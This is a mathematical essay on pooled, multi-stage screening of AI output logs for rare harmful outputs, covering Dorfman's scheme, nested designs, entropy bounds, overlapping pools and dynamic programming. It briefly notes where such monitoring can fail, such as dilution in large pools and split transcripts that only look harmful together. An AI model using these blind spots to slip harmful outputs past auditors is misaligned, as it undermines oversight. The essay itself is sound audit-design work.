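# Pooled screening in stages for rare harmful outputs in large AI logs, and what it costs

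## The audit problem and the idea of a pooled test

Group testing, or pooled testing, finds a few rare items in a large collection without examining every item individually. The tester combines many items and runs one test on the combination. A negative result clears all of them, and only a positive result calls for a closer look. Robert Dorfman proposed the method in 1943 for blood samples, and biologists, engineers and computer scientists have since used it for tasks such as DNA sequencing and finding faults in networks. Here the collection is a log of what an AI system has produced, and the rare items are harmful outputs. The question is whether pooling can find them at a much lower cost than reading the whole log.

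An output here means either a single reply from a model or the whole transcript of an agent, which is a model that carries out a task over many steps. Suppose a log holds ten million outputs and one in 10,000 is harmful, making 1,000 in total. A person who needs a minute for each output would take about 167,000 hours to read the log, which is more than 80 working years. A strong AI model can read it much faster, but at one cent per output a full pass still costs $100,000, nearly all of it spent on checking harmless outputs. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019) make the same point about testing every soldier for syphilis in *Group Testing*, a standard survey. Almost every result is negative, so each test yields little information.

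The prevalence, p, is the share of outputs in the log that are harmful (0.01% in the example), and q stands for 1 − p. A pool is a set of outputs that the reviewer judges together, and m is the number of outputs in it. A pooled test gives the whole pool one verdict, which is positive if the reviewer judges that at least one output is harmful and negative otherwise. A stage is one round of tests, and after the first stage the auditor tests only what was positive in the previous one.

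Tests can also miss something harmful or flag something harmless. Sensitivity is the chance that a test comes out positive when something harmful is present, and specificity is the chance that it comes out negative when nothing harmful is. The two can differ widely. *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Aldridge and Ellis, 2021) gives the laboratory PCR test for Covid-19 a typical sensitivity of 70–90% and estimates of specificity from 97.4% to 99.98%, so the test misses a fair number of infections but rarely reports one that isn't there. When positives are very rare, even a test with high specificity can raise far more false alarms than true ones. At 99% specificity, testing each of the ten million outputs individually would raise about 100,000 false alarms and at most 1,000 true ones.

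### Dorfman's proposal

The method first appeared in a five-page note, Dorfman's *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (1943). The United States Public Health Service and the Selective Service System, which ran the draft, wanted to weed out every man with syphilis among those called up. Each man gave a blood sample, which a laboratory analysed for syphilitic antigen. Dorfman kept the individual blood samples but sought to reduce the number of analyses. In his method, the laboratory mixes the sera of several men, for example five, and analyses the mixture. If it contains no antigen, all five men are clear after one analysis. If it does, the laboratory retests each of the five, using blood left over from the same draw. People still often call this two-stage design Dorfman's scheme.

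The saving from pooling depends on the prevalence, and Dorfman tabulated the best pool size for a range of rates. At 1%, pools of 11 cut the work to 20% of the analyses that single testing would need. At 5%, the best pools hold five men and the figure is 43%. It rises to 72% at a prevalence of 15% and 99% at 30%. Rates among the recruits spanned most of this range. According to a footnote, the rate among the first million selectees and volunteers was 1.85% for white men and 24.77% for men of other races. Among white men, it ran from 0.51% in Wisconsin to 5.05% in Arizona. By Dorfman's table, pooling would have saved about 73% of the analyses at a rate of 2% and only 9% at a rate of 25%.

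*Applications of Derandomization Theory in Coding* (2011) lists David Rosenblatt among a few researchers who may have worked on the idea with Dorfman. It is even less clear whether the army ever used it. Furstenau, Cocking and colleagues (2020), in *Sample pooling methods for efficient pathogen screening*, write that nobody applied it to syphilis, because the negative samples in a pool tended to dilute the antigen below the level of detection. But Sobel and Groll (1959), in *Group Testing to Eliminate Efficiently All Defectives in a Binomial Sample*, recall "a great saving" from pooled blood tests during the war. They refer only to "some particular disease", so both accounts could be true.

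Pooling did come into use later. *Pooling Experiments for Blood Screening and Drug Discovery* (Hughes-Oliver, 2006) reports that the World Health Organization issued recommendations in 1991 for testing pooled serum for HIV antibodies in areas where prevalence was below 2%, and that investigators had since made pooling work at 9%. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the University of Cambridge pooled samples from its students by "social bubble", typically about eight people. But in the 2026 edition of their survey, Aldridge and colleagues judge that pooling was not used very extensively in the pandemic, because rapid home tests became cheap and plentiful. These tests detected the disease less well than the laboratory test, but anybody could take one and get a quick result without organising pools. Similarly, the main alternative to pooling in an audit of AI logs is a cheap test on every output.

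### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose an auditor has 100 outputs, exactly one of them harmful, and assume for now that tests never err. Testing each output individually takes 100 tests. The auditor can instead divide the outputs into 10 pools of 10 and test each pool. Nine pools test negative, which clears 90 outputs. The auditor then tests the 10 outputs in the positive pool individually and finds the harmful one. The 10 pooled tests and 10 individual tests add up to 20, or 0.2 tests per output.

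The auditor can sometimes save one more test. If the first nine members of the positive pool turn out harmless, the tenth must be harmful, so testing it adds nothing. *Revisiting nested group testing procedures* (2016) calls this redundant test a logical inconsistency in Dorfman's scheme and describes a modified version that skips it. An auditor whose tests can err would probably want to run the tenth test anyway.

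The total number of tests depends on how many harmful outputs there are and how they are spread across the pools. If the log contains none, the audit ends after 10 tests. With two harmful outputs, it takes 20 tests if they are in the same pool and 30 if they are in different pools. If there are ten, one in each pool, every pool is positive and the audit takes 110 tests, more than testing each output individually. Aldridge and Ellis give an example with 15 people in pools of five, where finding two infected people takes eight tests if they are in the same pool and 13 if they are in separate pools. In an example from Balzer (2025), in *Multi-stage Group Testing with (r,s)-regular design Algorithms*, a factory tests 25 light bulbs in pools of five. Three faulty bulbs fall into three different pools, so the factory needs 20 tests, only five fewer than if it had tested each bulb.

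The auditor can split a positive pool of 10 into two pools of five before testing single outputs. This adds two pooled tests, but one comes back negative, so only five outputs need single tests and the total falls from 20 tests to 17. In a nested design, each positive pool is split into smaller pools until single samples remain. Armendáriz, Ferrari and colleagues (2021) study nested designs with any number of stages in *Group testing with nested pools*.

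Medical laboratories have seldom been able to use long chains of stages. A PCR run takes four to six hours, so Aldridge and Ellis consider only two stages. They add that a laboratory under pressure may lose track of samples over more stages, but accept that further stages may be well worth having with a fast and accurate test. Log audits seem better suited to many stages, because an AI reviewer can return a verdict in seconds or minutes, and the outputs are files that the auditor can copy into as many successive pools as the design requires.

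### What the auditor wants to know

Whether pooling is the right tool depends on the purpose of the audit. The auditor may need to find every harmful output, perhaps to warn everyone who received one. Or they may need only a few examples to show engineers what a failure looks like, or only the rate of harmful outputs, to see whether a new model is worse than the one it replaced.

Group testing grew out of the complete search. Dorfman opened the 1943 note by distinguishing it from ordinary quality control, where an inspector examines a sample and rejects the whole lot if too many of the sampled items are faulty. When the aim is to remove every defective unit, he wrote, "a sample inspection will clearly not suffice". In the imaginary log, a random sample of 10,000 outputs contains one harmful output on average and misses the other 999.

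An auditor who needs only examples can stop after finding a few. Reading single outputs at random, the auditor of that log would get through about 10,000 before finding a harmful one. With pools of 100, about one pool in a hundred is positive, so it takes around 100 pooled tests to find a positive pool and then at most 100 single tests to locate the harmful output. (This again assumes perfect tests.) Missing some harmful outputs does little damage to this kind of search. *Pooled Screening for Synergistic Interactions Subject to Blocking and Noise*, which deals with searches for factors that act in combination, similarly recommends rechecking positive pools when tests are error-prone, but accepting that some true positives will be missed and waiting for a later pool to reveal another. This approach is poorly suited to an audit that must find every harmful output.

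Estimating a rate from pools is older than Dorfman's note. Hughes-Oliver traces it to 1915, when McCrady worked out how to infer the density of bacteria in a fluid from the number of small samples in which a colony grew. She treats estimation and the identification of individuals as fundamentally different problems, and they call for different pool sizes. At 1% prevalence, Dorfman's table gives pools of 11 for identification, while a rule for estimation that she reports from Thompson (1962) gives pools of about 158, of which some 80% will test positive. If an auditor used pools that large in a complete search, about 80% of outputs would need individual tests, and most of the benefit of pooling would be lost. They work for estimation because the auditor learns the rate from the proportion of positive pools and doesn't need to test any outputs individually. Thompson warned that the approximation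 behind the rule can mislead when the number of pools is small.

A farmer or vet may not need to know the infection rate. Furstenau and colleagues note that many livestock programmes pool samples only to learn whether a herd is infected, without identifying which animals are. An auditor could likewise check only whether a log contains any harmful outputs, and stop at the first confirmed positive. A complete search, which aims to find every harmful output, demands the most of the method, and we assume that aim from here on.

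### Four premises

The savings in the worked example rest on four premises:

1. Harmful outputs are rare.
2. A pooled test costs about as much as a single test.
3. A pooled test still detects one harmful output among many harmless ones.
4. Tests seldom err.

All four premises are already present in Dorfman. Rarity is an explicit condition. The premise about cost appears in a weaker form, that observing a group must be "easier or more economical" than observing its members separately. The table of savings uses a stronger form, counting each pooled analysis as one test, the same as a single analysis. The premise about detection appears only in a footnote, which describes syphilis tests as sensitive enough to show a positive even at great dilution. Dorfman set errors aside. Hughes-Oliver calls the traditional assumptions of pooling "often blatantly unjustified", and there are new reasons to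 doubt some of them when the pooled material is a log of text. The sections below examine each premise.

Rarity is probably the easiest condition to accept, at least for serious harm in a widely used product. But the best pool size depends on the prevalence p, which the auditor does not know before the audit. Armendáriz and colleagues assume a known prevalence that is the same for everyone tested, and the rates in Wisconsin and Arizona show how wrong that assumption can be.

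The premise about cost looks much weaker. A tube of serum mixed from ten men takes one analysis, just as a tube from one man does, but a reviewer who receives ten transcripts has to read all ten. If the cost of a test rises in proportion to the length of what the reviewer reads, each pooled test in the worked example costs as much as ten single ones. The audit then costs 100 units for the pools plus 10 for the follow-up, which is more than the 100 units it would cost to read every transcript once. Pooling can only reduce the cost of the audit if judging a pool costs less than judging its members separately.

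A pooled test can become less sensitive as harmless outputs are added to the pool. *Is Group Testing Ready for Prime-time in Disease Identification?* (2020) reports that this effect, called dilution, is what scientists most often fear about pooling. How much sensitivity falls varies from test to test. Dilution may have defeated the syphilis scheme, whereas Armendáriz and colleagues cite laboratory work in which PCR could still identify Covid infections in mixtures of up to 32 samples. Pooling can also produce a positive result that no item would produce alone. Hughes-Oliver describes this in drug discovery, where compounds that do nothing separately can test positive together. Something similar could happen with outputs if two transcripts that look innocent separately amount to an attack when a reviewer sees them side by side. Testing each transcript separately would then find nothing, even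 though the pool tested positive.

Aldridge and Ellis find that Dorfman's scheme typically makes many fewer false positive declarations than single testing, but slightly more false negative ones. The scheme declares an output harmful only if its pool tests positive and the output then tests positive by itself. A harmless output must therefore pass through two positive tests to be flagged, while a harmful output is missed if either test is negative. An auditor who wants to find every harmful output would prefer fewer false negatives, even with more false positives, because outputs in a pool that tests negative are not tested again.

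## The cost of a staged design when tests never err

The cost of a pooled audit is easiest to work out when all four premises hold, because the auditor then only needs to count tests. Assume also that each output is harmful with probability p, independently of the others. The auditor wants to minimise the cost per output, which is the expected number of tests divided by the number of outputs. Testing every output individually has a cost of 1.

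### Two stages

Dorfman's scheme always spends one test on a pool of m outputs, and a further m tests if the pool is positive. A pool is negative only when all m of its outputs are harmless, which has probability q^m. The expected number of tests for the pool is therefore 1 + m(1 − q^m), and dividing by m gives the cost per output:

1/m + 1 − q^m

The term 1/m is an output's share of the pooled test, and 1 − q^m is the chance that the output will also need its own test. Larger pools lower the share but raise the chance. When p is small, q^m is close to 1 − mp for any sensible pool size, so the cost is close to 1/m + mp. The product of these two terms is p for every m, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have their smallest sum when they are equal. The terms are equal at m = 1/√p, where each is √p, so the best pool size is near 1/√p and its cost is near 2√p.

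At p = 0.001, the best pools hold 32 outputs and the audit takes about 0.063 tests per output, or 63,000 tests for a log of a million outputs. At p = 0.00001, the best pools hold about 316 outputs and the audit takes about 0.0063 tests per output. Harmful outputs are a hundred times rarer in the second log, but the number of tests per output falls only tenfold. The auditor therefore runs about 630 tests for each harmful output found in the second log, compared with about 63 in the first.

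Pooling stops saving tests when harm is common. The average number of tests per output is below 1 only if q^m is greater than 1/m, and pools of three satisfy this over the widest range of prevalences. Armendáriz and colleagues put the limit at p = 1 − 3^(−1/3), or about 0.307, and prove that adding nested stages doesn't raise it. They also cite Ungar's result that no pooling scheme beats testing each output individually once p passes about 0.382.

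### Adding stages

Suppose the pools hold m₁ outputs in the first stage, m₂ in the second and so on down to mₖ, where each size is a multiple of the next. A final stage tests outputs individually, so a design with k pool sizes has k + 1 stages.

The first stage uses 1/m₁ tests per output. A first-stage pool is positive with probability 1 − q^(m₁). If it is positive, the auditor splits it into m₁/m₂ smaller pools and tests each one, which adds an average of (1 − q^(m₁))/m₂ tests per output.

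For the third stage, it is tempting to multiply the chance that the first pool is positive by the chance that the second one is. That would count too few tests. If a second-stage pool contains a harmful output, so does the larger pool it came from, and with perfect tests the larger pool is certain to have been positive. The chance that the auditor reaches a given second-stage pool and finds it positive is therefore just 1 − q^(m₂), and the third stage adds (1 − q^(m₂))/m₃. (This step fails when tests can miss things, which changes the formula.) The same reasoning covers every later stage, and the single tests at the end add 1 − q^(mₖ). The total is:

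1/m₁ + (1 − q^(m₁))/m₂ + (1 − q^(m₂))/m₃ + … + (1 − q^(mₖ₋₁))/mₖ + 1 − q^(mₖ)

When k = 1, this reduces to Dorfman's cost. *Retrospective Economic Evaluation of Group Testing in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Balzer, Khowaja and Fuchs, 2026) gives the formula for three, four and five stages. The printed formulas are correct, although the paper's description of the later stages mistakenly multiplies the probabilities. Each term in the formula involves at most two neighbouring pool sizes, so we can choose the sizes by dynamic programming.

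### Why pools should shrink by a factor of three

Suppose that positive pools seldom hold more than one harmful output, and that the auditor splits each positive pool into b parts and tests every part. Narrowing a pool of about 1/p outputs down to one takes log_b(1/p) rounds of b tests, so finding each harmful output takes about b·log_b(1/p) tests, or (b/ln b)·ln(1/p). The factor b/ln b is smallest at b = e, about 2.718. The best whole number is 3, which gives a factor of 2.73. Splitting into two or four parts gives 2.89, about 6% more.

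The exact problem is harder, because pools can hold several harmful outputs and the sizes must be whole numbers. Armendáriz and colleagues prove that, for every p below 0.307, at least one of the best nested designs takes one of two forms. The first has a single pool size, which is 3 or 4. The second has several sizes. Its smallest pools hold two or three outputs, its first pools are three or four times as large as the next, and every other step is a factor of exactly three. At most four designs fit these rules for any given p, so an auditor who knows p can calculate the expected number of tests per output for each and pick the design with the fewest.

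They also prove that splitting each positive pool into three, with the right number of stages, takes at most 3p·log₃(1/p) + 6p tests per output on average. The leading term matches the rough estimate above of three tests per stage for each harmful output.

They conjecture that the smallest pools never need to hold two outputs, which would reduce the four candidates to two. Their numerical checks support this for every p above 2^(−51), or about four in ten million billion. No one could measure a lower prevalence in a real log, so a proof would matter for the theory but not for an auditor. If the conjecture holds, the best size for the first pool increases through 3, 4, 9, 12, 27, 36, 81 and so on as harmful outputs get rarer. The sizes with a factor of four are best only in narrow ranges of p. For example, 12 is best when p is between about 3.8% and 4.3%.

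Armendáriz and colleagues also bound the gap between the all-threes design and the best nested design for every p. The bound is loose at ordinary prevalences because one of its terms is 12p, which at p = 0.001 is two-thirds of the all-threes design's expected number of tests per item. The direct comparison of candidate designs is much better evidence at those prevalences.

### Two prevalences worked through

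At p = 0.001 the best design has seven stages, with pools of 729, 243, 81, 27, 9 and 3 and then single outputs. For a million outputs, the first stage takes about 1,370 tests and the second about 2,130. The number rises towards 3,000 in each later stage, or three tests for each of the thousand harmful outputs. The total is about 18,000 tests, or 0.018 per output, compared with 0.063 for two stages. A million is not a multiple of 729, so Armendáriz and colleagues fill the last pool with 188 dummy items, which raises the total only from 17,990 tests to 18,003.

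At p = 0.00001, the nested design starts with a pool of 59,049 outputs and has eleven stages. It needs about 0.0003 tests per output, while Dorfman's two-stage design needs 0.0063, about 21 times as many. The ratio is 3.5 at p = 0.001 and only about 1.7 at p = 0.01. Extra stages matter more as harm gets rarer because the number of tests per harmful output rises with the logarithm of 1/p in the nested design and with the square root of 1/p in Dorfman's. As p falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, that number rises from 18 to 31 in the nested design and from 63 to about 630 in Dorfman's.

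An auditor can get most of this saving without using all the stages. Armendáriz and colleagues show that with k well-chosen pool sizes, the expected number of tests per output is roughly (k + 1)·p^(k/(k+1)). This is 2√p for k = 1 and 3p^(2/3) for k = 2. The table gives the expected number of tests per million outputs, calculated from the full formula with near-optimal whole-number pool sizes.

| Number of stages | p = 0.001 | p = 0.00001 |
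|---|---|---|
| Two | 63,000 | 6,300 |
| Three | 29,000 | 1,400 |
| Four | 22,000 | 710 |
| Five | 19,000 | 490 |
| Best number (seven and eleven) | 18,000 | 310 |

At p = 0.001 there is little reason to use more than five stages. At p = 0.00001, adding a third stage to a two-stage design cuts the expected number of tests by more than three-quarters, and going from five stages to eleven still cuts it by over a third.

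These savings depend on very large first pools. Every output goes through the first stage, so the cost can't fall below 1/m₁. If a reviewer can't judge more than 81 outputs at once, the cost is at least 1/81, or 0.012, however rare harm is. At p = 0.00001, that minimum is about 40 times the cost of the design that starts with pools of 59,049 and about twice the cost of Dorfman's scheme with pools of 316.

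### The entropy bound

No design can push the cost below a certain limit, however many stages it has. Mézard, Tarzia and Toninelli (2007), in *Statistical Physics of Group Testing*, derive the limit by counting. Each test has two possible results, so T tests can produce at most 2^T different patterns of results. If Np of the N outputs are harmful, there are "N choose Np" possible sets of harmful outputs, and the auditor can only tell two sets apart if they lead to different patterns. T must therefore be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of sets. For a large log this is close to N times

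H(p) = p·log₂(1/p) + q·log₂(1/q)

H(p) is the binary entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the auditor is about one output before any test. A yes-or-no test yields at most one bit, so screening needs an average of at least H(p) tests per output.

The bound also explains why the nested design starts with such large pools. A test yields a full bit of information only when a positive and a negative result are equally likely. At p = 0.001, a test on a single output yields about 0.011 bits. Dorfman's pool of 32 is positive about 3% of the time and yields 0.2 bits. The pool of 729 is positive 52% of the time and yields almost a full bit.

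The bound H(p) is 0.0114 tests per item at p = 0.001 and 0.00018 at p = 0.00001. Dorfman's scheme needs 5.5 times that many tests at p = 0.001 and 35 times as many at p = 0.00001. The best nested design needs 1.6 and 1.7 times as many, respectively, and its ratio approaches 1.89 as p goes to zero.

Some designs need even fewer tests. Aldridge (2019), in *Rates of Adaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime*, notes that generalised binary splitting reaches the bound when the number of positives grows more slowly than the collection. Binary splitting repeatedly halves a positive pool until it isolates one positive item. According to Armendáriz and colleagues, the number of stages in such methods grows at least in proportion to the number of positives in the starting pool, whereas the nested design fixes its stages in advance. The extra stages do not seem worthwhile for most audits, because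 a nested design is already within a factor of two of the fewest tests possible.

The bound applies only to tests with two possible verdicts. A reviewer who reads a pool and also identifies the harmful output gives more than one bit of information, and could beat the bound.

### Overlapping pools

In a nested design, each output belongs to at most one pool per stage. The auditor can instead put each output in several pools at once and follow up only the outputs whose pools were all positive.

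Balzer illustrates this with the 25 light bulbs, three of them faulty, that took 20 tests in two stages. When each bulb goes into two pools of five instead of one, the first stage takes 10 tests. Nine bulbs are in two positive pools and must be tested singly, so the total is 19. In another example, the factory tests the suspect bulbs in pools of three before testing any singly, and needs only 15 tests. Most of that improvement is luck, because only six bulbs were still suspect after the first stage, and testing them singly would have brought the total to 16.

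In general, suppose each output goes into r pools of m outputs. The first stage costs r/m per output. A harmful output always needs a single test afterwards, and a harmless one needs it only if each of its r pools happens to contain something harmful. Aldridge and Ellis give the resulting cost for a large collection with randomly drawn pools:

r/m + p + q(1 − q^(m−1))^r

At p = 0.001, the best choice is to put each output in nine pools of 700, which takes 0.016 tests per output. Two stages with overlapping pools therefore need slightly fewer tests than seven nested stages. At p = 0.00001, the same formula gives about 0.00026 tests per output, compared with 0.0003 for eleven nested stages.

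The pools work well because about half of them are positive, so each test yields nearly one bit of information. Mézard and Toninelli (2007), in *Group Testing with Random Pools*, prove that this is the best two stages can do as p goes to zero, if the auditor must identify every harmful output with certainty. The ideal pools hold about 0.69/p outputs, each output belongs to about log₂(1/p) pools, and the number of tests approaches 1.44 times the entropy bound. For prevalences not close to zero, Aldridge (2020), in *Conservative two-stage group testing in the linear regime*, finds that putting every output in the same number of pools and making every pool the same size is still extremely close to optimal among two-stage designs that confirm each positive with its own test.

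The factor of 1.44 comes from requiring certainty. *Optimal Adaptive Group Testing* (Hahn-Klimroth and Loick, 2019) removes it by using more of the information in the first stage's results. If a harmless output's pools are all positive, each of them must also contain a harmful output. A harmful output, however, is typically the only harmful one in about half of its pools. The algorithm uses this difference to guess which outputs are harmful, then tests those individually and pools the rest again to catch mistakes. As the collection grows, the probability of finding every harmful output approaches 1, and the number of tests approaches the entropy bound. But the proof requires the number of harmful outputs to grow more slowly than the collection, and a product that produces them at a steady rate wouldn't meet that condition. The result also holds only in the limit, so it gives an auditor no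 guarantee for a single finite log.

With nine pools per output, the reviewer receives the whole log nine times in the first stage. This repetition adds no effort only if a pool of 700 takes the same effort to test as a single output. Aldridge and Ellis show that much smaller designs need only slightly more tests. At p = 0.005, the best design places each output in seven pools of 147 and needs 0.063 tests per output, while three pools of 62 need 0.072.

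Balzer proposes a compromise in which each output goes into two overlapping pools in the first stage only, followed by ordinary pooling. Balzer describes the gain over plain multi-stage pooling as small for p below 0.06, but the paper's formula implies a larger gain when harm is rarer. At p = 0.001, a three-stage design with two first-stage pools of 200 per output and then pools of six needs about 0.022 tests per output, compared with 0.029 for the best three-stage nested design. The nested design needs a fourth stage to reach 0.022, so doubling the amount of material in the first stage saves about one round of tests.

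### How much the cost varies

The formulas above give averages, and an auditor with a fixed budget also needs to know the spread. In Dorfman's scheme the number of tests for a pool is either 1 or m + 1, so its variance is m²·q^m·(1 − q^m). In the nested design the results of different stages are related, because a harmful output makes every pool that contains it positive. For designs in which each pool splits into b parts and the smallest pools hold b outputs, Armendáriz and colleagues derive the variance of the number of tests per first-stage pool:

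b² · Σᵢ b^(i−1) · (1 − q^(mᵢ)) · [q^(mᵢ) + 2·Σⱼ q^(mⱼ)]

Here i runs from 1 to k, and j runs over the stages before i. The first term in the square brackets comes from the uncertainty of each pool's own result, and the sum after it comes from the link between a pool and the larger pools that contain it.

For the design that starts at 729, with p = 0.001, a first-stage pool takes 13.1 tests on average, with a standard deviation of 13.3. Nearly half of these pools are negative and take one test. A pool with one harmful output takes 19, since it needs three tests in each of the six later stages. Over a million outputs these differences mostly cancel out, and the total is about 18,000 tests with a standard deviation of about 490. Dorfman's scheme takes about 63,000 with a standard deviation of about 990. The nested total varies more relative to its size (2.7% against 1.6%), but a budget of 20,000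 tests would almost certainly cover it. This assumes that the auditor knows p. If the true prevalence is double the assumed one, the overrun will be far larger than this random variation.

### The price of waiting

Extra stages save tests but take time, because each round can't start until the results of the previous one are in. Balzer derives the expected wait for designs of this type. If every round takes one unit of time, the average wait for a verdict at p = 0.001 is 1.85 units in the seven-stage design, compared with 1.03 in Dorfman's scheme. The seven-stage average is low because the first round clears about half of the outputs.

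Balzer and colleagues estimated the cost of delay in Covid-19 testing in Germany. In their model each stage takes a day, everyone without a verdict stays in quarantine, and those who can't work from home lose a day's output, valued at their income. The simulations use infection rates and incomes from Hamburg, Bremen and central Berlin. When nobody could work from home, the two-stage design was always the cheapest in Hamburg, at €140 to €250 per person. When everybody could, waiting cost nothing, and the best design had five stages at low to moderate prevalence and four at somewhat higher prevalence, at a cost of €10 to €60 per person. More expensive tests also favoured more stages. Balzer and colleagues assume perfect tests, and the exact figures depend on German wages, but the trade-off would be the same elsewhere.

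An auditor with a fast AI reviewer can almost ignore waiting time. At ten minutes per round, eleven rounds take less than two hours. With human reviewers who need a day per round, the same design takes more than two working weeks, and three or four stages look more sensible. The average wait also understates the wait the auditor cares about, which is the time to confirm a harmful output. Harmless outputs can drop out at any stage, but a harmful one tests positive in every round, so the auditor confirms it only in the last. If someone needs a warning about a harmful output, fewer stages may be worth the extra tests.

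## Choosing the stages by dynamic programming

Shrinking pools by a factor of three is best only if every test costs the same, pools can be as large as the design requires, the auditor can use any number of stages, and all outputs are equally likely to be harmful. If any of these conditions fails, the auditor has to search for the best design. Dynamic programming can find it without trying every design. It uses backward induction, which solves a chain of decisions from last to first.

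Dynamic programming works when the best way to finish depends only on the current position, not on how the auditor reached it. With perfect tests and independent outputs, a positive pool of nine leaves the auditor in the same position whether it came from a pool of 27 or one of 36, because the auditor knows only that it contains at least one harmful output. The auditor can therefore work out the best way to finish a positive pool of nine once and reuse the answer in every design that contains one.

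### A shortest path through the pool sizes

Each term in the nested cost involves only neighbouring pool sizes, so putting a larger pool in front of an existing design adds just one term. Armendáriz and colleagues use this fact to prove their results about factors of three. It also makes choosing the stages a shortest-path problem. We restate the cost formula as the recursion below, and we also let a test on a pool of m outputs have any cost c(m), with c(1) = 1. We keep c(m) = 1 in this section, and a later one lets the cost grow with the pool.

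Let V(m) be the expected cost per output of everything that follows the test on a pool of m, averaged over positive and negative results. A single test settles the matter, so V(1) = 0. For larger pools,

V(m) = min over d of [(1 − q^m)·c(d)/d + V(d)]

where d runs over the proper divisors of m, which are the smaller whole numbers that divide it exactly. If the pool is positive, the auditor tests parts of size d, at a cost of c(d)/d per output, and then continues from d in the cheapest way. As in the original formula, there is no need to multiply V(d) by the chance that the larger pool was positive. Once V is known for every size, the auditor chooses the first pool size m that minimises c(m)/m + V(m).

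Finding the cheapest nested design is a shortest-path problem on a graph whose nodes are a starting point and the pool sizes. An edge of length c(m)/m leads from the starting point to each pool size m, and an edge of length (1 − q^m)·c(d)/d leads from each m to each of its divisors d. Every nested design is a path from the starting point to 1, and its cost is the length of the path. For all sizes up to 59,049, the recursion compares about 600,000 edges, which should take a laptop seconds at most. If the reviewer can't judge pools above a certain size, the auditor leaves those sizes out of the graph.

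### A case with pools of up to twelve

Suppose 5% of outputs are harmful and a pool can hold at most 12 outputs. The auditor calculates V for the smallest pools first. If a pool of two or three tests positive, the only next step is to test each output individually, so V(2) = 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 and V(3) = 0.143.

For a pool of four, going straight to single tests takes an expected 0.185 tests per output. Going through pairs takes 0.185/2 + V(2) = 0.190, so single tests are slightly better. For a pool of nine, single tests take 0.370 per output, while going through pools of three takes 0.370/3 + V(3) = 0.266. V(3) was already calculated using the best follow-up to a positive pool of three, so the auditor doesn't need to work that out again.

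| Pool size m | Chance of a positive result | Best next size | V(m) | Total cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.098 | 1 | 0.098 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.476 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 1 | 0.185 | 0.435 |
| 5 | 0.226 | 1 | 0.226 | 0.426 |
| 6 | 0.265 | 2 | 0.230 | 0.397 |
| 8 | 0.337 | 2 | 0.266 | 0.391 |
| 9 | 0.370 | 3 | 0.266 | 0.377 |
| 10 | 0.401 | 2 | 0.298 | 0.398 |
| 12 | 0.460 | 3 | 0.296 | 0.379 |

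Pools of seven and eleven can only split into single outputs, and they need more tests per output than pools of five. The shortest route goes from nine to three to one and uses 0.377 tests per output. Armendáriz and colleagues also calculate that this design is best for every prevalence between about 4.3% and 11.0%. An auditor who prefers a larger pool could start with twelve and need only 0.002 more tests per output.

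### A limit on the number of stages

An auditor who can afford only a few rounds of tests needs to keep track of how many remain. The recursion then has two state variables, the pool size m and the number s of further stages allowed:

V(m, s) = min over d of [(1 − q^m)·c(d)/d + V(d, s − 1)]

V(1, s) is 0 for every s. V(m, 0) is infinite for any larger pool, because a positive pool with no stages left would stay unresolved. For a design with S stages, the auditor minimises c(m)/m + V(m, S − 1) over m. The computation grows only linearly with the number of stages.

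In the example above, a limit of two stages means that every item in a positive pool must be tested singly. The total for pools of nine then rises from 0.377 to 0.481. Pools of five already went straight to single tests, so their total stays at 0.426 and they become the best choice. The limit therefore also changes the best size for the first pool. Armendáriz and colleagues mention a web page where users can look up the best design under a limit on the number of stages or the size of the first pool.

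### Outputs with different risks

So far we have assumed that every output is equally likely to be harmful. In practice, an auditor often has reason to suspect some outputs more than others. Suppose output i is harmful with a known probability pᵢ, and let qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ. The number of possible designs becomes enormous, because the auditor must now decide which outputs to pool together as well as how many.

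Frank Hwang solved the two-stage case in 1975. According to Malinovsky's *Sterrett Procedure for the Generalized Group Testing Problem* (2016), Hwang proved that when outputs are listed in order of risk, the best pools for Dorfman's scheme are made of consecutive outputs. The auditor therefore only has to decide where to cut the list. A dynamic programme finds the cuts by working out which division of the first k outputs needs the fewest tests on average, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For N outputs, the number of steps is proportional to N².

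Sorting outputs by risk can reduce the number of tests. For example, an auditor might have two outputs with a 1% risk and two with a 40% risk. If the auditor pairs each low-risk output with a high-risk one, each pair has about a 41% chance of testing positive, and the scheme takes 3.62 tests on average. Pooling the two low-risk outputs and testing the high-risk ones individually takes an average of 3.04.

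Solving group testing by backward induction is an older idea. In 1959, *Group Testing to Eliminate Efficiently All Defectives in a Binomial Sample* treated the population as a known, finite number of units, whereas earlier work on blood tests had treated it as very large and unknown. With a finite list, backward induction can start from the last unit. Sobel and Groll used this method to find the best multi-stage designs for units of equal risk.

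Malinovsky, Haber and Albert (2020), in *An optimal design for hierarchical generalized group testing*, extend this approach to unequal risks. They number the outputs from the safest to the riskiest and require every pool to be a run of neighbours in that order. Two functions then describe everything the auditor needs to know:

- H(n) is the expected number of tests for outputs n to N when the auditor has tested none of them.
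- h(R) is the expected number of further tests for a run R that the auditor knows to contain at least one harmful output.

Write Π(R) for the product of the qᵢ in a run, which is the chance that all of its outputs are harmless. To find H(n), the auditor considers every possible first pool R that starts at output n. If it has k outputs,

H(n) = min over k of [1 + (1 − Π(R))·h(R) + H(n + k)]

The 1 is the test on the pool, the middle term is the follow-up if the pool is positive, and the last term is the cost of dealing with the rest of the list. The recursion starts from H(N + 1) = 0. (Anyone coding it should follow the derivation in the paper's appendix, because the printed pseudocode adds the 1 twice.)

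For h(R), the auditor cuts the positive run into a safer part A and a riskier part B, and tests A. There are two possible results:

- If A is clean, B must contain the harmful output. The auditor skips the test on B and goes straight to splitting it, for a total of 1 + h(B).
- If A is positive, the auditor also tests B as a whole. The total is 2 + h(A) + (1 − Π(B))·h(B).

The factor 1 − Π(B) appears because the outputs in B return to their original risks when A tests positive. A positive result for A already implies that the run R contains something harmful, so R's own positive result is no longer evidence about B. Sobel and Groll proved this for equal risks, and Malinovsky (2018), in *Conjectures on Optimal Nested Generalized Group Testing Algorithm*, states it for unequal ones.

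The two cases combine neatly. Let G(R) be (1 − Π(R))·h(R), the expected follow-up cost before the auditor knows whether R is positive. The recursion for h then becomes

G(R) = min over cuts of [(1 − Π(R)) + (1 − Π(A)) + G(A) + G(B)]

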